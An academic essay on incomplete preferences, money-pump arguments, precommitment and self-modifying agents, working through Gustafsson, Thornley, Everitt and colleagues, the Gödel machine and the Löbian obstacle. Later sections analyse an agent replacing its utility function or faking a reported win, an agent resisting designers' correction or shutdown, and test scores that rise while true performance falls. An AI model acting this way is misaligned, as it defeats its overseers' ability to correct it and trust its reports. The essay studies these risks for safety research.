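Kenneth Arrow proved a more general theorem of this kind in 1951. It concerned voters but also applies to an agent's criteria. Sen showed in 1970 that measuring differences within each criterion does not help if the agent can't compare a difference in one with a difference in another. Going by the majority of criteria doesn't work either, because it can produce circular preferences. In 1954 Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth, and 17 of them had circular preferences, preferring one partner to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Weights avoid Arrow's result by comparing the sizes of differences across criteria, and Nash's rule avoids it by letting a third option affect the comparison between two others.

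The tenant can also avoid it by giving up the demand for a complete ranking, but then she still has to choose. She could wait for an option that is clearly better than another. *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice* (Gerasimou, 2012) models a person who takes an option only if no other option beats it and it beats at least one. Such a person puts off choosing between $X^+$ and Y, but takes $X^+$ if the original X is also on offer, because $X^+$ beats X. This may explain why adding an inferior product to a shelf can increase sales of a similar, better one. The rule is poor advice, since the presence of X gives her no reason to prefer $X^+$ to Y. The tenant could instead pick any permitted option and keep to it, though she may lose out if she later switches.

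### A money pump for incomplete preferences

Suppose the tenant has a contract for $X^+$. A broker will offer to swap it for Y and then, if she accepts, to swap Y for X. She knows about both offers. She doesn't prefer $X^+$ to Y or Y to X, so she might accept both, and end up with X when she could have kept $X^+$ for nothing. Chang suggested this money pump in 1997. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses it in an argument that rational preferences must be complete. His premises, slightly simplified, are these:

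1. If two options are unranked, they remain so when one of them gets slightly worse.
2. It is irrational to end up knowingly with something worse than what one could have kept for free.
3. If a series of choices is irrational, and the person's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
4. What it is rational to choose at any point depends only on the options still available.
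5. Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the person actually does later.

After the tenant has given up $X^+$, only X and Y are available, so taking X is not irrational. If she makes both swaps, the irrational one must therefore be the swap of $X^+$ for Y. The rationality of that swap can't depend on what she does next, so it is irrational even if she then keeps Y.

This alone doesn't show that her preferences will lose her anything, because she can refuse the broker's first offer. Gustafsson's next step is to show that the broker can exploit her caution. Suppose she again holds $X^+$, and the broker makes up to four offers in a known order. If she accepts one, the series ends, and if she refuses them all, she keeps $X^+$:

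| Offer | Flat | Rent | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 2 | X, slightly worse | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| 3 | Y | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 4 | Y, slightly worse | 0.38 | 0.68 |

She reasons backwards from offer 4, where she would have no preference between the worse version of Y and $X^+$, and so might take either. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave her with the worse version of Y, and can't lead to anything she prefers to Y, so she would accept offer 3. At offer 2 she is in effect choosing between the worse version of X and Y, and again might take either. Refusing offer 1 could therefore leave her with the worse version of X, and can't lead to anything she prefers to X. She accepts offer 1 and ends up with X, although she could have kept $X^+$ by refusing every offer.

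### Refusing anything worse than what one gave up

One objection is that the tenant could refuse all four offers. Thornley generalizes this into a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. If the tenant swaps $X^+$ for Y, she will then refuse X. In the longer series, she can safely refuse offer 1 because she knows she won't later accept a worse version of X. She can also safely refuse offer 3.

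Thornley also proves that the policy never requires her to act against her preferences, provided she knows what is coming, can reason backwards, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the policy forbade B, because B is worse than some A she had turned down, and left only C, which is worse than B. By transitivity, C would also be worse than A. She would then have known when she turned down A that everything ahead was worse, so she would have kept A.

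Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* extends this to decisions under uncertainty. He starts from a rule Bradley proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). The rule discards any option worse than another, and then any option exactly as good as a discarded one. Petersen's agent applies this rule to whole plans, and breaks ties by excluding plans that were worse than another plan available earlier. He proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. This holds even if the agent's preferences are not fully transitive, as long as no cycle of "at least as good as" contains a strict preference.

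Gustafsson rejects policies of this kind because they depend on options that are no longer available. After the tenant has swapped $X^+$ for Y, having once had $X^+$ is a sunk cost, and only X and Y should matter. Elga made a similar point about the bettor who is offered a second bet. Thornley can answer that the tenant needs no special reason to refuse X, because she doesn't prefer it to Y. This shows that she can avoid the loss without acting against her preferences, but not that taking X would be irrational. Someone who thinks that rational preferences must make every such loss irrational can therefore still side with Gustafsson.

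Thornley is mainly concerned with predicting what an agent will do, and for that it is enough that the policy is available. Some writers on AI safety have argued that advanced artificial agents will maximise expected utility, because "coherence theorems" show that any other agent is liable to sure losses. Thornley replies that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, is not about losses. Money-pump arguments are, but they rest on premises that an agent's designers need not accept, and Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness.

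The policy requires a bounded agent to remember what she has turned down and to know what is coming. Suppose the tenant gives up $X^+$ for Y and the landlord of Y unexpectedly cancels, leaving only X and a flat worse than X. Both are worse than $X^+$, so the policy as worded forbids her to take either, but she should obviously take X. Thornley would blame her loss on missing information and not on her preferences, which seems right, but she still needs an exception for such cases.

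### Has she completed her preferences after all?

A tenant who takes Y in place of $X^+$ and then always refuses X behaves like someone who prefers Y to X. This suggests that the policy protects her only by implicitly completing her preferences. Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents* that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments that complete them. An agent who refuses any swap that looks worse on some weighting can benefit from such commitments. Suppose she holds X and can swap it for Y, and then Y for $X^+$. She refuses the first swap because Y is worse on some weightings, and so misses a sure improvement that she would get by committing in advance to both swaps. Thornley objects that she misses the improvement because she evaluates only the next swap, and that an agent who compares whole plans does not need to complete her preferences.

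Petersen answers the charge of hidden completion by distinguishing what an agent may do, what she must do and what she actually does. He imagines a mule that can't rank hay and water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't show that it preferred the hay before it set off. Similarly, the tenant's plan to take Y and keep it was one of several that her preferences allowed.

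A critic can answer that only behaviour matters, and that the tenant acts as if she had drawn a weight at random before the first offer and kept to it. Many series of choices do fit some weight. For instance, swapping $X^+$ for Y and then refusing X fits any weight below 0.475. But someone with a weight of 0.4 would accept a slightly higher rent or longer commute to make sure of getting Y instead of X. The tenant would not, so an observer could tell the two apart by offering such trades before she had chosen anything. And if she takes Z when X and Y are available, as Sen's standard allows, no weight on rent and commute can explain her choice, though some other complete ranking could.

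The charge is more serious when she can't foresee her options. If she gives up $X^+$ for Y without expecting to see X again, and X then comes up, the policy forbids her to choose it, although her preferences left the choice between X and Y open. Each such surprise may settle the choice between another pair of options. Petersen proved that the number of choices settled this way has a limit, which depends on how many of the options are mutually incomparable, and that she always remains free to choose among some options.

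## Agents that can change themselves

A tenant who resolves never to take a flat worse than one she has refused restricts her later choices. People often do this, even when they lose something by it, because they expect to choose badly otherwise. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Strotz (1955) opened *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, an economic theory of such behaviour, with Ulysses' order to his crew.

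Strotz assumed that people give a pleasure less weight the further off it is. Suppose the tenant will get a bonus in June. She can spend it at once on a trip worth 10 to her, or save it until July for a trip worth 12. Her weights fall steeply at first and then level off, from 1 for the present to 0.7 for a month ahead, 0.5 for five months and 0.48 for six.

| When she decides | Value of the June trip | Value of the July trip |
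|---|---|---|
| January | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.48 × 12 = 5.76 |
| June | 1 × 10 = 10 | 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 |

In January she plans to wait, but in June she spends the money, although nothing unexpected has happened. Strotz proved that a person can count on keeping to her plans only if each extra month of delay reduces the weight she gives a pleasure by the same proportion, so that a pleasure $d$ months away has the weight $k^d$. With $k=0.9$, the July trip is worth 1.08 times as much as the June trip whether she compares them in January or in June.

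An account locked until July would solve the tenant's problem, and in January she would give up as much as 0.76 of the 5.76 to have one. Strotz called restricting one's later choices in this way precommitment. He had his own nine-month salary paid over twelve months, even though this meant giving up interest. If no such account exists, she can choose the best of the plans she will carry out, which Strotz called consistent planning. She should then assume that she will spend the bonus in June, so she should not put down a deposit on the July trip.

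Strotz thought people would bind themselves more often if they were surer of their future tastes and opportunities. Someone who might lose her job, for example, would be unwise to lock away savings she may soon need. Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, criticized economists for discussing precommitment without dealing with self-control itself. In their 1981 model, a far-sighted planner restrains a series of short-sighted doers.

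The tenant wants to wait in January and to spend in June, so it is unclear which judgement should count. Strotz wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". Jon Elster, who made Ulysses the model for a general theory of self-binding in 1979, took a similar view. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) recounts that he later interpreted weakness of will as a collective action problem between a person's different selves. Each self does better by spending, though they might all do better if they all saved. Strotz suggested letting people bind themselves as long as the commitment starts a couple of years later, so that none of the dates it covers is close enough to distort their judgement.

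### Choosing to be irrational

Ulysses limits what he can do but keeps his ability to reason. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who temporarily disables his. A robber threatens to kill the man's children unless he opens his safe. Even if he opens it, the robber may kill the whole family, because they could help the police find him. So the man takes a drug that makes him irrational for a few minutes. The robber sees that threats no longer work and has little reason to carry them out.

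Taking the drug was rational, because it gave the family its best chance. What the man does under its influence, such as telling the robber to go ahead and shoot, is irrational. Parfit saw no contradiction in this, since the two judgements concern different acts. David Gauthier disagreed, holding that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Thorstad's level separation, on which the traveller's hotel booking is irrational but her way of searching is rational, supports Parfit's view. So does the example, because the drugged man is no longer acting on reasons.

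The drug protects the family only because the robber can see its effects. If the man had taken it in secret, he would have lost his judgement for nothing. Whether others can see the change also matters in formal models of agents that change themselves.

### Changing a policy or a goal

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that can rewrite their own programs. At each step $t$, the agent acts and then observes a result. Its policy $\pi$ is the rule that chooses its next action based on everything that has happened so far. Learning from experience does not change the policy, because the rule already specifies the response to each experience. A utility function $u$ gives each step a score between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies a score $n$ steps ahead by $\gamma^n$, where $\gamma$ is less than 1, and adds the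 results. A future that scores 1 at every step therefore has a total value of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

An agent that can change its policy chooses two things at once, an act in the world $\check a_t$ and the policy it will follow at the next step:

$$a_t=(\check a_t,\ \pi_{t+1})$$

An agent that can change its values chooses its next utility function instead, and from then on follows a policy that is best by the new standard:

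$$a_t=(\check a_t,\ u_{t+1})$$

In either case, the agent can stay as it is by choosing the policy or utility function it already has. Changing values can produce any behaviour that changing policy can, because every policy is optimal for a utility function that gives 1 for following that policy and 0 for anything else.

How the agent evaluates such a change depends on which utility function it uses and which policy it expects to follow afterwards. Let $h$ be the history up to and including the next result, and let $V(h;\pi)$ be the expected value of what comes after $h$ under the policy $\pi$. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways to value an action:

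$$\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\big[u_{t+1}(h)+\gamma V(h;\pi)\big]\\
\text{ignorant:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\big[u_t(h)+\gamma V_t(h;\pi)\big]\\
\text{realistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\big[u_t(h)+\gamma V_t(h;\pi_{t+1})\big]
\end{aligned}$$

The hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. The ignorant and realistic agents use their current utility function throughout, as the subscript on $V_t$ indicates. The ignorant agent assumes that it will keep acting as it does now, while the realistic agent takes into account that a new policy will determine its later actions.

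Their example is a program that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for winning. It discovers a bug that would let it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the program now earns 0.5 per step. After the change, it would have no reason to play well and would earn only 0.1 per step by its original utility function.

| Agent | Value of staying the same | Value of making the change |
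|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change because its new utility function will give it the maximum score forever. The ignorant agent expects to play just as well afterwards, so it doesn't care either way and might make the change by accident. The realistic agent expects 0.5 for the current step and 0.9 for all the later ones, and doesn't make the change.

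Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by its original utility function. Suppose the agent considers a successor that would act badly after some possible observation. After every other observation, this successor could do no better than the current policy. Since the agent assigns every observation a nonzero probability, the successor has a lower expected value, and the agent rejects it. The same reasoning applies to whichever successor it does choose. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as switching to faster code that behaves in the same way. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) made an earlier argument that agents able to change their utility functions would choose not to. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's proof shows only that some optimal policy avoids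 such changes, which is true even of ignorant agents.

Parfit's father foresees what the drug will do to him and judges it by his present concern for his children, yet he adopts a worse policy. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that what an agent observes never depends on its changes to itself, because the robber reacts to the change in the father. The theorem does not cover Strotz's saver either. Its model has a constant discount rate, and its agents' values change only when they choose to change them. The saver's values change between January and June whether she likes it or not, so in January she has good reason to interfere.

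The realistic agent is safe only by the standard of its original utility function. If its designers made a mistake in that function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant its values to improve as it learned, it may turn itself into one that no longer learns. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with its observations, for instance by making the chess program report a win. Hibbard proposes defining utility in terms of the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations. In one of his examples, an agent has to match a quantity that it can only infer. It could feed itself false observations, but that would make its guesses worse, so it prefers accurate ones.

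### Small errors that grow

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) drop that assumption in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*. Their agent starts with a policy whose expected value is within a small amount $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. It can still deteriorate badly, even though it foresees its changes and judges them by its current utility function.

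The reason is discounting. Suppose that the policy the agent will have adopted by step $t$ loses an amount $L$ from then on, measured at step $t$. At the start, the agent values that loss at only $\gamma^{t-1}L$. Its tolerance therefore guarantees only that

$$\gamma^{t-1}L\le\varepsilon,\qquad\text{so}\qquad L\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}}$$

and that $L$ is no more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is all there is to lose. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the greatest possible loss rises by about 11 per cent at each step:

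| Step | Greatest possible loss from then on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 21 | 0.08 |
| 41 | 0.68 |
| 61 | 5.56 |
| 67 | 10 (everything) |

For example, the agent could work perfectly for 66 steps and then turn itself into one that earns nothing. Measured from the start, the loss is $0.9^{66}\times 10$, which is just under 0.01 and so within its tolerance. Heavier discounting can make the decline faster. With lighter discounting, at $\gamma=0.99$, the agent would have to work perfectly for more than 900 steps before it could earn nothing and stay within the same tolerance.

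Errors in what the agent wants or believes do not build up in this way. Suppose the agent optimises perfectly, but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step. It misjudges the total value of any policy by at most 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. In the worst case, it overrates the policy it chooses by 0.1 and underrates the best one by 0.1, for a loss of 0.2. This limit is the same at every step, because the agent sees no gain in moving further from a utility function it already accepts. If its probabilities for the next observation are off by up to 0.01, the limit is higher, about 1.65, but it doesn't grow either.

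If later steps really matter less, the agent has made no mistake, since it valued the whole decline at less than 0.01. The decline is a problem if the agent's designers care about the distant future and used discounting only to make the calculation manageable, as Tětek and colleagues think likely. The bound also holds only on average. An agent with the same tolerance could change itself into one that loses 9 if a one-in-a-thousand event occurs, because the expected loss is only 0.009.

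These are worst cases, and they do not show that a typical agent would deteriorate, or how fast. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time, that nobody corrects it, and that it runs indefinitely. They also set a fixed limit on the size of its errors, whereas a more realistic model might allow larger errors but make them rare. They ignore any effects its changes have on the rest of the world, although a real program runs on the same hardware as everything else it does.

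The contrast with an ordinary agent comes partly from the definitions. Tětek and colleagues describe an agent that tolerates $\varepsilon$ as one that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best whatever has happened so far, but their theorem about self-modification requires this only at the start. If every successor had to meet the same standard from its first step, the loss could never exceed $\varepsilon$. An agent could adopt that rule, but it would then have to establish how a program will behave before running it. Knowing its own weakness would not be enough, because it could make the same errors when reasoning about that weakness.

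### Proving that a change is an improvement

Bounded optimality leaves the choice of program to a designer. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine that would choose its own programs by proof, which he called a Gödel machine. While it carries out its ordinary task, part of it searches for proofs about its own code, starting from axioms that describe its hardware, its surroundings, its utility function and its initial program. It rewrites itself only if it can prove that

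$$\text{expected utility of switching now}\;>\;\text{expected utility of searching on}$$

The right-hand side includes any better rewrite the machine might find later, so the machine doesn't accept a small gain when waiting would be better. A rewrite can also replace the search procedure, so a single test covers the choice of a program, the choice of a way to choose programs, and so on. But the guarantee depends on the axioms being correct, and the machine may search for a very long time without proving anything useful.

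A further difficulty arises when the new program will itself make decisions by proof. Suppose a robot acts only if it can prove in a formal system $T$ that the action is safe, and it is thinking of building a successor that follows the same rule. The robot knows that its successor will press a button only if $T$ proves that pressing it is safe. To approve the successor, it needs to get from "$T$ proves that pressing the button is safe" to "pressing the button is safe". That looks trivial, but the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that $T$ can't generally supply this step. If $\Box\varphi$ means "$T$ proves $\varphi$", then

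$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box\varphi\to\varphi),\ \text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi$$

So $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$" only if it can already prove $\varphi$. The robot would have to check in advance everything its successor might do, even though it is building the successor to make those decisions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013. Gödel had found a special case in 1931. If $\varphi$ is "0 = 1", the implication means that $T$ is consistent, which $T$ can prove only if it is inconsistent.

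The robot can trust a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Let $T_1$ be $T$ plus the assumption that whatever $T$ proves is true. A robot that reasons in $T_1$ can approve a successor that reasons in $T$, but that successor can approve only one that reasons in a still weaker system. A robot that starts with ten such assumptions, each stating that whatever the system below it proves is true, can approve a line of ten successors, the last of which reasons in $T$.

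People trust their future judgement without proving it sound, and an agent that relies on probabilities rather than proof can do something similar. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors come to trust the probabilities they will assign later. But this result is about beliefs in the long run, and it doesn't guarantee that any particular change an agent makes to itself is sound.

Even an agent that did not have to trust its successor's proofs would need a way to tell improvements from other changes. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic check can do this perfectly. A perfect check would take a current program and a proposed replacement, always finish with a verdict, and accept every real improvement and nothing else. In their simplest case, a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1, and 0 if it outputs anything else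 or runs forever.

Suppose that such a perfect check exists and that the current program scores 0. Now propose a replacement that works as follows:

1. It runs the check on itself as the proposed replacement.
2. If the verdict is "accept", it outputs 0.
3. If the verdict is "reject", it outputs 1.

The check is imperfect whether it accepts this program, which is then no improvement, or rejects it, in which case the program is a real improvement. A standard theorem of Stephen Kleene's guarantees that a program can refer to its own code as step 1 requires.

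Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, but they extend it in several ways. A search that has to find only one improvement among many proposals can't always succeed either, even if it can read the code that generates them. A check that uses random numbers can't keep its chance of error below one in three for every pair of programs. Hiding the check from whoever writes the proposals makes the troublesome program harder to construct, but that program still exists. The theorem doesn't cover checks that consult a person.

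Either half of the requirement is easy to meet alone, since a check can reject every change to avoid bad ones or accept every change to avoid missing good ones. A Gödel machine with correct axioms never accepts a bad change, so it must miss some good ones, and Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many. Proving that a replacement is better may require proving that the machine's present program will run forever without an answer, and no proof system can prove every such fact.

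### When the measured score rises and the true one falls

Recent AI systems named after the Gödel machine, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, test their changes and keep those that seem to work, as *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) explains. They do not look for proofs. Moser and colleagues show that testing can be perfectly reliable if it is limited enough. Suppose each program has a fixed number of steps in which to answer, and the agent considers a fixed number of proposals. The agent can then run every proposal up to the step limit and adopt the first one that scores higher than its current program. The troublesome program would have to run this whole procedure inside itself, which takes more steps than the limit allows, so it scores 0 and the agent ignores it.

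This guarantee concerns the score within the time limit, which may differ from what the agent really wants. Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes in which the first score rises at every step while the second falls. Suppose there are ten tasks. The original program does all ten correctly but always finishes too late. Each change makes one task fast and ruins another:

| Changes accepted | Right and on time | Right but late | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
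|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

This happens because the test scores a late answer the same as a wrong one. It doesn't require self-reference or a proposer who is trying to cheat. If late answers are worthless, as they are to a chess player who has run out of time, the measured score is right and the program has improved. If they still have value, Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the test with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss. It is an open question how much the true score could fall between longer tests if the proposals adapt to their schedule.

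### Completing one's own preferences

An agent whose values conflict may seem able to improve itself more easily by settling the conflict in advance. A realistic agent with the wrong goal might resist being shut down, and Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to build artificial agents that do not. Wentworth and Lorell wrote *Why Not Subagents* partly in response. If agents with incomplete preferences do better by completing them, they may not keep the gaps in their preferences that Thornley's proposal relies on.

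Their example is a pair of friends, David and John, who share a pizza. Either can veto a swap:

| Pizza | Worth to David | Worth to John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes it, and if they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. They might both gain if each gave up one veto, depending on how often each offer comes. Suppose they start with mushroom half the time and anchovy the other half. Someone offers them anchovy 20 per cent of the time when they have mushroom, and pepperoni 80 per cent of the time when they have anchovy.

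| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Both give up a veto | 40% | 20% | 40% | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| John does, and David does with a chance of 1 in 4 | 40% | 50% | 10% | 2.1 | 1.6 |

The second agreement is bad for David, who loses too much anchovy. In the third, they draw lots when they sign, with the odds set so that they get anchovy exactly as often as before. This only replaces some mushroom with pepperoni, and both gain 0.1. The same reasoning applies to one person who rejects any change that worsens either rent or commuting time. Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a gain is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't rank some third option against either. They conclude that an agent will keep making such commitments until a utility function fits its preferences.

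They also list weaknesses in the argument. The friends look ahead when they sign the agreement but consider only the next swap when they trade. If they disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no odds that suit them both. And if they later learn more about the offers, committing to a fixed set of preferences may be a mistake.

The mismatch in foresight underlies Thornley's objection that an agent that compares whole plans doesn't need such commitments. An agent that considers only the next swap won't notice that it is missing anything, so it has no motive to change either. The remaining case is a far-sighted designer building a short-sighted agent. Wentworth and Lorell mention this case and add that evolution or a training process could act as the designer. Their argument is convincing there, but it is then about what designers gain, not what agents will do to themselves.

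Even a designer needs to know which offers are likely. Suppose a short-sighted tenant has to choose between flats X and Y. It is equally likely that someone will later offer an improved X to whoever holds Y, or an improved Y to whoever holds X. If she chooses X with probability $p$, her chance of missing an improved version of the flat she chose is

$$0.5\,p+0.5\,(1-p)=0.5$$

whatever $p$ is, so committing her to one flat in advance gains nothing.

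*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives separate proofs for agents that look ahead in different ways. An agent that makes a fresh plan at every step avoids foreseeable losses as long as the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. An agent that reasons backwards from its last decision avoids them even without that condition. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that many decision theorists accept gaps in rational preferences if the gaps could be filled without contradiction, a standard an agent can meet without ever filling them.

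An agent with little memory or time may still have a reason to complete her preferences. Comparing whole plans takes effort, and Thornley's policy requires the tenant to remember every flat she has turned down. If she fixes the weight on rent at 0.4, she can rank any two flats immediately and forget the ones she has rejected. But Strotz's reason for leaving money unlocked applies here too. She may later change her mind about the weight, so she would do better to fix it only for this search.
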